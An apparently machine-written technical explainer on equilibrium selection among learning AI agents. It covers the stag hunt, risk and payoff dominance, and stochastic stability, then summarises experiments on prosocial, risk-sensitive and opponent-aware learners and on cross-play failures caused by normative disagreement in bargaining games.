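# Equilibrium selection among learning AI agents

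## The stag hunt and what theory predicts about learners

Equilibrium selection is the problem of predicting which stable outcome a group will reach when the game it plays has several. Game theorists first posed it for players who reason about one another, and later for populations in which successful behaviour spreads. It also arises for learning agents, which are computer programs that adjust their behaviour in response to numerical rewards. Two such programs can end up in a pattern of play that is worse for both than another, even though neither can do better by changing its behaviour alone. The problem falls within cooperative AI, which *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) defines as AI research that tries to help individuals, whether humans or machines, find ways to improve their joint welfare.

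A set of strategies, one per player, is usually considered stable if it is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Players can be in a Nash equilibrium even if they would all gain by changing strategies together.

The stag hunt, named after a story in Rousseau's discourse on inequality, is the simplest game with this difficulty. Each hunter either joins the other in hunting a stag or goes off alone after hares. Hares are a sure thing. A stag is worth more, but a hunter who turns up alone gets nothing, or gets hurt. In the notation of Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, each player receives h when both hunt and m when both play safe; when only one hunts, the lone hunter receives g and the safe player c. The game is a stag hunt when h > c ≥ m > g. The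 worked example here takes its numbers from Dafoe and colleagues:

| Payoff to the row player | Partner hunts | Partner plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt** | h = 1 | g = −1.2 |
| **Play safe** | c = 0 | m = 0 |

If both hunt, a player who switches drops from 1 to 0. If both play safe, a player who switches drops from 0 to −1.2. Both outcomes are therefore Nash equilibria. (In a further equilibrium each player hunts with probability 6/11, but the slightest shift in either player's probability sends both away from it.)

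Harsanyi and Selten (1988), in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, used two criteria to choose between such equilibria. The payoff-dominant equilibrium gives every player more than the other does, and here it is joint hunting. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action is the better reply to a partner equally likely to take either action. Against such a partner, hunting earns the average of 1 and −1.2, or −0.1, and playing safe earns 0. The safe equilibrium is therefore risk-dominant, so the two criteria select different equilibria.

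Harsanyi and Selten put payoff dominance first in such cases, but they knew that the justification was open to question, as van Damme and Carlsson (1993) point out in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*. The argument for payoff dominance, which goes back to Thomas Schelling's idea of tacit bargaining, is that players know they would agree to hunt if they could talk, so they can reach the same conclusion without talking. Van Damme and Carlsson reply that this comes close to simply assuming collective rationality. They give the example of a bet that pays $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and costs $90,000 if the stranger declines. Mutual acceptance is payoff-dominant, but accepting makes sense only for someone at least 90% sure that the stranger will accept, and they suspect that many people would hesitate even after a conversation. Harsanyi (1995), in *A new theory of equilibrium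 selection for games with complete information*, tried another approach, which uses the strength of each player's incentives to estimate a probability for each equilibrium and selects the most likely one.

These theories describe what rational players should expect of one another. A learning agent may not reason this way, and its behavior depends on where the learning process leads from a given starting point.

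### The threshold and the two basins

Suppose an agent gives probability p to its partner hunting. Hunting then earns ph + (1 − p)g on average, and playing safe earns pc + (1 − p)m. Hunting is at least as good when p(h − c) ≥ (1 − p)(m − g), that is, when p is at least

p* = (m − g) / (h + m − g − c).

The numerator is what an agent loses by hunting alone, and the denominator is that loss plus the gain from joining a partner who hunts. In the worked game, p* = 1.2/2.2, or about 0.545. Because this threshold belief exceeds one half, the safe equilibrium is risk-dominant. This is not true of every stag hunt. With g = −0.8, the threshold would be about 0.44, and joint hunting would be both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant.

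Peysakhovich and Lerer use the threshold to explain where simple learners end up. Two agents play repeatedly, each starting with a belief about how likely the other is to hunt. In each round, an agent chooses the better reply to its belief, sees what its partner did, and moves its belief towards what it saw. If both beliefs start above p*, both agents hunt, so both beliefs rise and they keep hunting. If both start below p*, neither agent hunts, so both beliefs fall and they continue not to hunt. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a learning process ends at that equilibrium.

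The outcome is harder to predict when the agents' starting beliefs lie on opposite sides of the threshold. Suppose agent 1 starts at 0.6 and agent 2 at 0.3, and each moves its belief a tenth of the way towards its partner's last action. Agent 1 hunts and sees its partner play safe, so its belief falls to 0.54. Agent 2 plays safe and sees its partner hunt, so its belief rises to 0.37. Both beliefs are now below 0.545, and the pair settles on safety. If they had started at 0.9 and 0.5, agent 2's belief would have crossed the threshold first, at 0.55, and the pair would have settled on hunting. If every pair of starting beliefs is equally likely, about 30% of pairs start with both beliefs below the threshold and about 21% with both above it. Nearly half start with one belief on each side, and their outcome depends on the details of the learning rule.

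The boundary also depends on g and c, which agents receive only while they are miscoordinating and their beliefs are still changing. Once play settles at either equilibrium, they earn only h or m. With h and m fixed, lowering g from −1.2 to −5 raises the threshold from 0.545 to 0.83, and raising c from 0 to 0.5 instead raises it to about 0.71. A designer who compares only the settled outcomes will therefore miss much of what determines which one the agents reach. The boundary also moves if an agent values its partner's reward as well as its own, which is the change that Peysakhovich and Lerer study.

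### Rare mistakes in a large population

In the dynamics described so far, the starting point determines which equilibrium the players reach. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) removed that dependence by adding mistakes that never stop. In its model, strategies that do well spread through a finite population, but any agent may also switch at random in any period. These random switches, called mutations, sharply reduce the set of outcomes the population can show in the long run. In symmetric two-action games with two strict equilibria, meaning equilibria at which a player who switches alone always does worse, only the risk-dominant equilibrium remains.

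This is because it takes fewer simultaneous mistakes to move the agents from hunting to safe play than the other way. In an example with 100 agents, each one replies every round to the share of hunters in the round before. If all of them play safe, 55 must hunt by mistake before hunting becomes the better reply, because a share of 0.54 is still below the threshold of 0.545. If all of them hunt, 46 mistakes are enough to make safe play the better reply, because only 54 hunters remain.

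If each agent errs independently with a small probability ε, the chance of 55 mistakes in one round is roughly proportional to ε⁵⁵, and the chance of 46 to ε⁴⁶. The ratio of time spent hunting to time spent playing safe is therefore on the order of ε⁹, or about 10⁻¹⁸ when agents make one mistake in a hundred. As mistakes become rarer, the share of time the population spends at the safe equilibrium approaches 1, whatever it did at the start, even though every agent would be better off at the hunting equilibrium.

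The count is rather sensitive to its assumption that agents err equally often in both equilibria. If agents are more careful when things are going well, they might err with probability ε when all play safe but ε^1.2 when all hunt. For ε = 0.01, that means one error in a hundred against about four in a thousand. Leaving the hunting equilibrium is then as unlikely as 55.2 mistakes at rate ε, which is more than the 55 needed to leave the safe equilibrium, so the selection reverses in favor of hunting as ε approaches zero.

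A more practical objection is how long the population takes to switch. With an error rate of one in a hundred, the chance that 46 or more agents out of 100 err in the same round is about 4 × 10⁻⁶⁴, so a population that starts out hunting stag will keep doing so for about 10⁶³ rounds. The theorem is correct about the long run, but it doesn't apply to any process that stops sooner.

*Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (Ellison, 1993) examines how fast such systems converge and how that speed depends on who meets whom. Ellison found that when everyone in a large population is equally likely to meet everyone else, history largely determines play over a finite horizon, so the outcome again depends mostly on which basin of attraction the population starts in. But when agents interact only with a few neighbours, they can move towards the risk-dominant equilibrium within a reasonable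 time.

The mechanism is easy to see if the 100 agents are arranged in a ring, where each plays with its two neighbours and replies to what they did last. An agent with one hunting and one safe neighbour plays safe, because a hunting share of one half is below the 0.545 threshold. If two adjacent agents in a ring of hunters switch to safety by mistake, each has the other as a safe neighbour, so both stay safe, and the hunters on either side of them switch in the next round. The safe stretch grows by two agents a round and covers the ring in 49 rounds. If each agent errs once in a hundred rounds, some adjacent pair errs together about once every hundred rounds. A stretch of hunters in a safe ring loses an agent at each end every round.

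Ellison's reply therefore answers the objection for sparse networks, but the objection still holds for large, well-mixed populations. In the worked game, local contact lets the poor equilibrium spread quickly. If the threshold were below one half, the same mechanism would spread hunting just as fast.

### Agents that seek or avoid risk

All of this assumes agents that compare average payoffs. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, drop that assumption. Their agents value an uncertain payoff R by

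(1/β) log E[exp(βR)],

where E denotes the average over the partners an agent might meet. As β approaches zero this becomes the ordinary average. For small β it is close to the average plus β/2 times the variance, so a positive β makes an agent risk-seeking and a negative β makes it risk-averse. Take the coin-flipping partner again. Hunting against that partner has an average payoff of −0.1. An agent with β = 1 values it at about +0.41, and one with β = −1 at about −0.61. Playing safe is worth 0 to both, because c and m are equal and leave nothing uncertain.

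Setting the values of the two actions equal gives a new threshold:

p* = (exp(βm) − exp(βg)) / (exp(βh) − exp(βc) + exp(βm) − exp(βg)).

In the model, one randomly chosen agent at a time revises its action. It usually takes the better reply by its own valuation, but with a small probability it takes the other action. The earlier argument from counting mistakes still holds with the new threshold. For 100 agents in the worked game, the counts are as follows.

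| β | Threshold | Mistakes from all safe to all hunting | Mistakes back | Equilibrium selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (risk-seeking) | 0.29 | 29 | 72 | Both hunt |
| 0 (risk-neutral) | 0.545 | 55 | 46 | Both play safe |
| −1 (risk-averse) | 0.79 | 79 | 22 | Both play safe |

Mohammadi and colleagues prove the general version. For any fixed β, once the population is large enough, the share of time spent at one equilibrium tends to 1 as the noise vanishes. That equilibrium is joint hunting if the threshold is below one half and joint safety if it is above. A single cutoff value of β separates the two results whenever the payoff-dominant equilibrium differs from the equilibrium with the better worst case. They differ in every stag hunt, because a lone hunter's payoff, g, is lower than anything a safe player can receive.

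In the worked game the cutoff is about 0.17, which is a mild taste for risk. An agent with that β values a coin flip between 0 and 1 at about 0.52 instead of 0.50. With g = −5 the cutoff would be about 0.68. These figures depend on the scale of the rewards, because β multiplies the payoff inside the exponential. A programmer who multiplied every reward by ten would have to divide β by ten to keep the behaviour unchanged. Mohammadi and colleagues obtain the same pattern under the logit rule, by which agents make a mistake less often the more payoff it loses them, but the cutoff in the worked game rises to about 0.25. Close to the cutoff, the population size that the theorem requires may grow without limit.

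Risk-seeking agents can take losses on the way to the better equilibrium. When 30% of the population hunts, an agent with β = 1 already prefers to hunt, although hunting earns −0.54 on average at that point. The agents do well only if enough others also start to hunt, which the theorem ensures by assuming that the whole population has the same β. Mohammadi and colleagues leave open what happens when risk attitudes vary within a population or change over time.

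They also report simulations over a limited time, with two populations of 100 agents that prefer different equilibria. They ran 250 simulations for each combination of risk attitudes, each starting with half of each population taking each action and lasting 1,500 revisions. As one population became more risk-seeking, more runs ended near its preferred equilibrium, and the switch occurred close to where the theory predicts. These results support the long-run theorem less than they may appear to, because at the noise level used an agent errs only about once in 22,000 revisions, so most runs would have contained no mistakes. The starting point and the order in which agents happened to revise determined how those runs ended, so the simulations are better evidence about basins of attraction than about rare escapes from them.

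### From these theorems to trained agents

Agents in current experiments mostly learn by independent learning, in which each agent treats the others as part of its environment; Peysakhovich and Lerer call this reactive training. They note that the classical results assume large populations and low mutation rates, but hold that the qualitative lesson carries over to many other learning processes. For the matrix game one can check this directly. Policy gradient methods shift an agent's action probabilities in whatever direction raises its average reward. If the partner hunts with probability q, a small increase in the agent's own probability of hunting changes its average reward at the rate

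q(h − c) − (1 − q)(m − g) = (h + m − g − c)(q − p*).

In the worked game this is 2.2(q − 0.545). The agent learns to hunt more when its partner hunts more often than the threshold of 0.545, and less otherwise. This is the belief-based rule with the partner's actual behaviour in place of a belief. Two agents that both start out hunting half the time are just below the threshold, so they drift towards safety. Risk dominance therefore gives the right prediction for this pair within a short training run, but because of where the agents start rather than because of rare mistakes.

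Group size also matters for the argument that counts mistakes. When two agents each respond to the other's last move, the share of hunters each one faces is either 0 or 1. A single mistake therefore unsettles either equilibrium, whatever the threshold, and counting mistakes can't select between them. In somewhat larger groups, the selection criteria stop agreeing with each other. Van Damme and Carlsson analyse an n-player game in which hunting yields 1 if everybody hunts and 0 otherwise, while playing safe always yields x. With two players, the safe equilibrium is risk-dominant once x exceeds one half. Under Harsanyi and Selten's definition, this cutoff falls to about 0.28 with five players and approaches zero as the group grows, but under Werner Güth's rival criterion it stays at one half for any number of players.

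The theorems apply less directly to deep networks, the many-layered neural networks behind most current learning agents. A network that plays a video game has to discover a joint hunt as a long sequence of moves rather than make a single choice between hunting and safety, and a change to its weights that affects its behavior in one situation affects others too. Such an agent may not start near even odds of hunting. If an untrained pair almost never completes a hunt by accident, each agent's partner in effect plays safe nearly all the time, and the pair begins deep inside the safe basin even if the payoffs make hunting risk-dominant.

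## Experiments with agents trained together in stag hunts

If ordinary training starts a pair of agents in the safe basin, a designer can try to move the basin's boundary. Peysakhovich and Lerer do this by changing an agent's reward. Their agent maximises (1 − α) times its own reward plus α times its partner's, where α is its prosociality. A selfish agent has α = 0, one that weighs both rewards equally has α = 0.5, and a selfless one has α = 1. The game itself stays the same, and the method is meant for a designer who may control only one of the agents.

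### How prosociality moves the threshold

To a prosocial agent, hunting alone is worth (1 − α)g + αc, because the partner who stayed safe receives c. Playing safe while the partner hunts is worth (1 − α)c + αg. The two outcomes in which the agents match are still worth h and m. The agent therefore hunts when

ph + (1 − p)[(1 − α)g + αc] ≥ p[(1 − α)c + αg] + (1 − p)m,

and solving for p gives the new threshold:

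p* = ((m − g) − α(c − g)) / (h + m − g − c).

Since c is greater than g, the threshold falls as α rises. In the worked game it drops from 0.545 for a selfish agent to 0.273 at α = 0.5. An agent with α = 0.5 in fact has a threshold below one half in every stag hunt. Against a partner that flips a coin, a mismatch gives the pair a total of g + c whichever of them hunts, so the choice comes down to h against m. (A footnote in the paper has the test for risk dominance the wrong way round.)

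Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that making either player more prosocial enlarges the hunting basin, even if the other player stays selfish. The table shows how much it grows for the belief-based learners described earlier, assuming the worked game and equally likely starting beliefs. The remaining pairs could reach either equilibrium.

| Agents with α = 0.5 | Pairs certain to hunt | Pairs certain to play safe |
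|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 30% |
| One | 33% | 15% |
| Both | 53% | 7% |

Policy gradient learners benefit too. Two selfish agents that both start out hunting half the time gradually learn to choose the safe action. If one agent instead has α = 0.5, its threshold is well below its partner's hunting rate, so it quickly learns to hunt more. The selfish agent hunts slightly less at first, but starts hunting more once its partner's hunting rate passes 0.545.

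One agent is enough here because both agents rank the two equilibria the same way. Once one hunts stag reliably, the other does best by joining in, and both get more reward. A designer who cares only about their own agent's payoff can therefore have a reason to make it value its partner's payoff too. The theorem also covers symmetric games with more than two actions, as long as every pair of actions forms a stag hunt, but not games in which the players prefer different equilibria.

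Hunting becomes weakly dominant (never worse than playing safe, whatever the partner does) only at α = (m − g)/(c − g). In the worked game this threshold is 1, because c = m. Raising c to 0.5 would lower it to about 0.71. Peysakhovich and Lerer are wary of values near 1, because in more complicated games a selfless agent may learn behaviour that is bad for both itself and the pair. An agent with α no higher than 0.5 gives up its own reward only when the total rises, so their experiments compare α = 0 with α = 0.5.

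### Where one prosocial agent was enough

In the matrix experiment, h was 2, m and c were both 1, and g varied. The selfish threshold is therefore (1 − g)/(2 − g), which is 0.5 at g = 0 and 0.75 at g = −2. An agent with α = 0.5 has half the selfish threshold. Selfish pairs trained by policy gradient often failed to hunt when hunting alone carried a high penalty. Making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial, though neither change guaranteed a hunt.

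With five agents, the effect of making some of them prosocial depended on the network connecting them. Each agent chose one action and played it against all its neighbours. In a star network, making the central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that the whole group would hunt, because the four outer agents have no other partner and so follow the centre. In a fully connected network, a single prosocial agent was only one of every other agent's four partners and had little influence. Even several prosocial agents sometimes made little difference.

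Prosociality worked least well in the weak-link game, where five players each choose an effort level from 0 to 5 and receive A times the lowest effort in the group, minus their own effort. Everyone choosing 5 is best for all, but any shared level is an equilibrium. Groups coordinated poorly even when every agent was prosocial and A was high. One reason may be that if all five choose at random, at least one picks zero about 60% of the time, and then nobody else's effort earns anything. The prosocial agents weighed their own reward equally with the group average, so each unit of effort reduced their combined reward by 0.6 instead of 1, but it still earned nothing while someone else was at zero.

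Peysakhovich and Lerer then moved to games in which agents have to learn whole sequences of moves from raw pixels. Three of them take place on a five-by-five grid:

- In Markov Stag Hunt, picking up a plant earns 1 point. Two agents that step on the stag together earn 5 each, but an agent that steps on it alone loses points. The stag moves towards whichever agent is closer.
- In Harvest, a young plant gives 1 point to the agent that picks it, while a mature one gives 2 points to both agents. Waiting pays only if the partner waits too.
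- In Escalation, the agents earn a point each whenever they step together onto a marked square. If one breaks the streak, the other pays a penalty proportional to its length.

The fourth, Escalation Pong, applies the previous idea to an Atari game. Both agents gain a point each time one of them hits the ball. When one misses, the other receives a penalty that grows with the length of the rally.

Prosociality helped in all four games, but by different amounts. In Harvest, one prosocial agent clearly helped, except when the risk was extreme. In Markov Stag Hunt, one prosocial agent made little difference, and both agents needed to be prosocial. In the two Escalation games, payoffs changed smoothly with the risk and the number of prosocial agents, because agents can learn to keep a streak going a little longer without committing to the longest one.

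Peysakhovich and Lerer attribute the difference between Harvest and Markov Stag Hunt to what agents happen to experience while exploring. In Harvest, agents moving at random often pick up mature plants, and once one agent learns to wait, the other easily learns to as well. In Markov Stag Hunt, the stag chases the nearer agent, so that agent is likely to step on it alone and take a loss. Even a prosocial agent then learns to keep away. If both agents are prosocial, the partner also has a reason to come over, because joining the hunt spares the first agent that loss. In a version where the stag ran away, the agents never learned to hunt because they almost never reached it together by chance, and a lower threshold helps little without that experience.

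The method also has drawbacks. A prosocial agent can be exploited in a social dilemma, where a player can gain by taking advantage of a cooperative partner. Adding the partner's reward can also slow learning when the agent has little influence over that reward, because it then mostly adds noise. Finally, the method relies on the partner adapting. If the partner in the worked game always hunts 40% of the time, an agent with α = 0.5 will hunt, since 0.4 is above its threshold, and will lose an average of 0.32 a round, while a selfish agent would play safe and lose nothing.

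### Training across many games

These agents each learned a single game. In *Deep Learning Across Games*, Condorelli and Furlan (2025) trained two neural networks on about a billion random games, almost none of which appeared twice. Each network saw both players' payoffs and chose a probability for each of its actions. Training reduced the square of each network's regret, where regret is how much more the network could have earned with its best action against the other network's choice.

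On new two-by-two games with several equilibria, the networks chose the risk-dominant one 99% of the time, and 97.6% of the time when a different equilibrium was payoff-dominant. When the players' payoffs differ, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses from deviating alone. In the worked game, that product is 1 for hunting and 1.44 for safety, so networks of this kind should play safe.

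The result fits the prediction of Kandori, Mailath and Rob, but the networks probably reached it through a different process, since nothing in their training corresponds to rare mistakes in a settled population. Condorelli and Furlan found that when they hid the opponent's payoffs, each network learned the action with the highest average payoff against a random opponent. In a symmetric stag hunt, that is the risk-dominant action. Networks that can see both sets of payoffs may start out similarly, while their opponent is still unpredictable, and then settle into the risk-dominant equilibrium.

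The pattern was weaker in games with three actions per player. The networks chose the risk-dominant equilibrium in 76% of the games with several equilibria. When the risk-dominant and payoff-dominant equilibria differed, the networks chose the risk-dominant one 65% of the time and the payoff-dominant one 29% of the time.

The student dissertation *Learning Correlated Equilibrium Via Neural Network Regret Minimisation* (Sampat, 2026) tested whether earlier experience could change this preference. Sampat first trained similar networks on two million stag hunts. Joint hunting was very attractive in the early games, and in the later ones the safe payoff rose from 1 to 4.5, compared with 5 for a joint hunt. By the end of this training, the networks chose the payoff-dominant equilibrium in 99.5% of test stag hunts where the two criteria disagreed. Sampat then trained them on three million random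 games, and the figure fell to zero early in this phase and stayed there.

This is good evidence that the preference for hunting was fragile, but weaker evidence that risk dominance replaced it, because the networks moved to the risk-dominant equilibrium in some games and mixed their actions in others. They also seem to have stopped well short of learning to play these games properly. Their average regret on random games was 14% of the payoff range, compared with 0.1% for Condorelli and Furlan's networks and about 26% for random play. The trained networks still chose the payoff-dominant equilibrium in a few standard test games. Sampat takes this as a trace of the earlier training, but it's hard to be sure without a comparison group that skipped the stag hunts.

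### Agents that anticipate a partner's learning

An agent can also stay selfish but take into account that its partner is learning. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026) studies this using Meta-MAPG, an algorithm that looks several learning steps ahead. Meta-MAPG adds two terms to the ordinary policy gradient. The own-learning term accounts for how an agent's current behaviour affects its own later updates, and the peer-learning term accounts for how that behaviour affects its partner's later updates.

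In the worked game, suppose the agent hunts with probability p and its partner hunts with probability q. If the partner learns by ordinary policy gradient with step size η, its next update changes q by 2.2η(p − 0.545), so hunting more now makes the partner hunt more later. The agent's reward rises with q at the rate p(h − g) + (1 − p)(c − m), which is 2.2p here. Multiplying the two effects gives a one-step peer-learning term of 4.84ηp, which always pushes the agent towards hunting. With η = 0.1 and p = 0.5, the agent learns to hunt more once q is above about 0.44, rather than the 0.545 needed without the term. With the term, two such agents that start out hunting half the time end up hunting.

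In their own stag hunt, Shcherbinin and colleagues trained pairs from 441 evenly spaced starting points. The share of pairs that ended up hunting together rose from 27.0% with ordinary policy gradient to 42.6% with Meta-MAPG. They then removed each of Meta-MAPG's terms in turn, with 100 runs per method, and repeated the test in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a repeated game in which each player is tempted to defect even though both do better if they cooperate.

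| Method | Success in the stag hunt | Success in the iterated prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 27% | 8% |
| With own-learning term only | 27% | 8% |
| With peer-learning term only | 42% | 32% |
| With both (Meta-MAPG) | 42% | 37% |

The peer-learning term accounts for the whole gain in the stag hunt and most of it in the other game. Larger updates don't explain the gain. When Shcherbinin and colleagues raised the learning rate of ordinary policy gradient to match the size of Meta-MAPG's early updates, its success rate stayed at 27%. Strengthening the correction raised the share of successful starting points to as much as 63%.

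If the correction stays on, it can hold the agents slightly away from any equilibrium of the original game, because the peer-learning term generally doesn't vanish at a Nash equilibrium as the own-learning term does. Shcherbinin and colleagues therefore use the correction to steer the agents into the better basin and then phase it out, after which ordinary policy gradient takes them to the equilibrium. Phasing it out matters more for their convergence proof than it did in practice. Over 80 runs, the success rate was 42.5% with the phase-out and 41.25% without it.

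The correction helped mostly at starting points along the boundary between the basins. This is probably because the peer-learning term in the formula for the worked game is proportional to p, so an agent that hardly ever hunts gets almost no push. This is a serious limitation for deep networks, which may start far inside the safe basin. When Shcherbinin and colleagues tried neural networks in Overcooked, a cooking game, they used a kitchen where neither cook could make soup alone. The median score over 25 runs was zero for every method. The peer-learning version had a higher average than ordinary training, 4.77 against 3.10, but a single run that scored 117 accounted for nearly all of its average. Ordinary training succeeded in four runs.

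### Risk-averse learners in a spatial stag hunt

In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026) changed the agents' attitude to risk. Two agents move around a nine-by-nine grid, each collecting either a stag from a corner or a hare from near the starting points, and then meet to receive their payoffs. An agent that brings a hare always gets 2, while an agent that brings a stag gets 4 if the other also brings a stag and 0 otherwise.

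Risk-neutral agents learned to bring stags, as did the less risk-averse pairs, which earned a combined return near 60 per episode. The most risk-averse pairs settled on hares and earned about 20. This roughly threefold gap is larger than the payoffs alone would produce, since two stags are worth only twice as much as two hares, so the most risk-averse pairs must also have made fewer successful exchanges.

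With these payoffs the threshold is 2/4, exactly one half, so neither equilibrium is strictly risk-dominant, although Gonzales and colleagues call the hare outcome risk-dominant. Even a slight change in risk attitude should therefore matter. Under the rule that Mohammadi and colleagues use, where a negative β means risk aversion, the threshold in this game simplifies to 1/(1 + exp(2β)), which is 0.55 at β = −0.1 and 0.88 at β = −1. Any risk aversion therefore makes hare the predicted long-run equilibrium for a large population.

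The experiment matches the theory on the direction of the effect but not on where the switch occurs, since mildly risk-averse pairs still brought stags. Two features of the experiment could explain the difference. The agents can see what their partner is carrying and can swap before they meet, so bringing a stag is less risky than in the matrix game. The algorithm also computes both agents' behaviour jointly at each step, unlike independent learning.

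This result calls for some caution because it comes from a single random seed and the paper uses its risk parameter, τ, inconsistently. A larger τ means more risk aversion in the main definitions but less in the experiments. The learning algorithm can also affect the outcome when the threshold is one half. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) compared algorithms in a stag hunt with this threshold (h = 5, c = 3, m = 2 and g = 0). Three of them reached joint hunting in all 30 runs, while the others did not do so consistently.

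Gonzales and colleagues also tested what happened when one agent sometimes ignored its training and repeated a fixed action. Pairs that had learned to bring stags lost a large share of their return, while the cautious pairs kept most of theirs. But the cautious pairs started with lower returns, so keeping a larger share did not necessarily leave them with more. For example, a pair that keeps all of a return of 20 earns less than one that keeps 40% of a return of 60.

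## Experiments with separately trained agents that favour different equilibria

The agents described so far trained alongside the partners they later played with, so each pair could settle into an equilibrium together. Agents built by different companies may not train together. Suppose one developer's agents have all learned to hunt in the worked stag hunt example, and another's have all learned to play safe. Each group is at a Nash equilibrium, but when a hunter meets a safe player, the hunter gets −1.2 and the safe player gets 0.

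Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, treats the release of separately trained agents as a game between their developers. Each developer chooses a learning algorithm to deploy, and its payoff is the long-run reward that algorithm earns against the others. This game has many equilibria, because agents that meet repeatedly can sustain almost any division of the gains by threatening to punish departures from it. Clifton's example is an asymmetric version of Chicken, in which each player wants the other to give way. If the players take turns giving way, they average 1.75 and 0.5 a round. If they instead give way in a ratio of 12 rounds to 7, each averages about 0.9. Both arrangements are stable and arguably fair, but an agent trained to enforce one may end up in a long fight with an agent trained to enforce the other.

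Developers who share a goal can still train agents that favour different equilibria. For example, two developers could both want their agents to take turns, but train them to expect different players to give way first. Clifton adds that agents need compatible beliefs about each other. An agent that can commit to a threat will do so if it expects its target to give in. If it overestimates how seriously the target takes the threat, the target refuses and the threatener carries it out, which is the worst outcome for both. In Clifton's model, threats are never carried out when the two agents start from the same beliefs.

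Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for the Alignment Newsletter, agreed that these problems are hard but preferred to say more broadly that the best action for an agent depends heavily on its partner, which its designer may not know much about. In the comments under the post, he described Clifton's two problems as part of the larger problem of not knowing everything about the other player, and argued that developers who could coordinate completely might as well deploy a single agent. Another commenter replied that developers may be able to agree on some things but not everything, and that agreeing in advance is a different task from coping with a failure to agree.

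Shah's description also covers partners that play badly. Clifton's narrower description isolates a failure that can occur even when both agents have learned their games well. Researchers can test for this failure by pairing well-trained agents from separate training runs.

### Bargaining problems and welfare functions

Developers who discussed the stag hunt in advance would presumably agree to hunt. Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, study games in which even well-meaning developers could disagree. They distinguish these from easier kinds of coordination:

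- In a pure coordination problem, the players have identical payoffs and several equally good equilibria. They only need to match.
- In a bargaining problem, there are several efficient equilibria, meaning that no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for the other, and the players have opposed preferences over them.
- A bargaining problem is symmetric if swapping the players' positions leaves it unchanged. Any impartial rule then treats the players alike, so a coin toss between their favourite equilibria is an obvious compromise.
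- In an asymmetric bargaining problem, rules that are all impartial can recommend different outcomes.

Their main example is a version of Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. If both choose Bach, player 1 gets 4 and player 2 gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they go to different concerts, neither gets anything. A welfare function is a rule that scores outcomes for the group, and three common ones each give a different answer:

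| Outcome | Payoffs | Sum | Worst-off player's payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose Bach | 4, 1 | **5** | 1 | 4 |
| Shared coin toss | 3, 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | **4.5** |
| Both choose Stravinsky | 2, 2 | 4 | **2** | 4 |

The product rule, which comes from John Nash, multiplies the players' gains over what they would get if bargaining failed, which here is zero. Each rule has advantages the others lack. If player 2's payoffs were doubled, for instance, the sums for Bach and Stravinsky would be equal, but the product rule would still select the coin toss. However, under the product rule a player can end up worse off when there is more to share.

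The criteria used for the stag hunt don't select an equilibrium here either. Neither equilibrium is payoff-dominant, and the product of the two players' losses from deviating alone is 4 at both, so neither is risk-dominant. Prosocial agents that weigh both rewards equally would choose Bach, but this amounts to adopting the sum of the rewards as the welfare function. Stastny and colleagues call it normative disagreement when developers have separately trained their agents to follow different welfare functions.

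### Pairing agents from separate training runs

Stastny and colleagues compared two games that have a single obvious cooperative outcome with two asymmetric bargaining problems. The first two games were the iterated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player collect coins on a grid. Each player gains 1 for any coin it takes but loses 2 whenever the other player takes a coin of its colour, so both do best if each collects only its own colour. The bargaining problems were a repeated version of the Bach or Stravinsky game above and a modified Coin Game with cooperative coins and disagreement coins. In the modified game, a player can punish its partner by waiting, which stops either kind of coin from being collected.

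The experiments used agents trained with two algorithms. One of them, LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), accounts for how an agent's behaviour affects its partner's next update, much like the peer-learning term in Meta-MAPG. LOLA is not given a welfare function, so any norm its agents follow is a by-product of training.

Approximate Markov tit-for-tat learns one policy that maximises an explicit welfare function and another that minimises the partner's reward. During play, the agent follows the cooperative policy and tallies what its partner gains by departing from it. If the tally indicates defection, the agent switches to the punishing policy for a limited time.

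Some of the tit-for-tat agents maximised the sum of rewards. Others maximised an inequity-averse function, which is the sum minus β times the gap between the players' recent rewards. Ignoring how the function averages rewards over time, Bach scores 5 − 3β and Stravinsky scores 4, so an inequity-averse agent prefers Stravinsky when β is greater than one third.

To compare results across games without favouring one welfare function, Stastny and colleagues used a normalised score:

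score = the largest value, over the welfare functions w, of [w(outcome) − w(failure)] / [w(best) − w(failure)].

A pair scores 1 if both agents always choose Bach or both always choose Stravinsky, and 0 if they always go to different concerts. This measure is generous, because a pair can score 1 even if one agent has given in to the other's norm.

Agents can be tested with the partners they trained with (self-play) or with partners from other training runs (cross-play). In the prisoner's dilemma and the original Coin Game, agents usually still cooperated in cross-play. In the bargaining problems, scores fell slightly in cross-play when the two agents had the same welfare function and sharply when they had different ones.

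Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues tested LOLA agents on the Bach or Stravinsky game in *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a working draft from March 2021. Over 40 training runs, payoffs in self-play averaged 2.69 for player 1 and 1.34 for player 2. Almost every pair had settled on always choosing Bach, always choosing Stravinsky, or alternating between them. In cross-play the averages fell to 1.30 and 0.70, even though the same algorithm had produced all the agents. The players could have secured about as much while ignoring their partners. Player 1 can guarantee itself an average of 1.33 by choosing Bach at random a third of the time, and player 2 can guarantee 0.67 by choosing it two thirds of the time.

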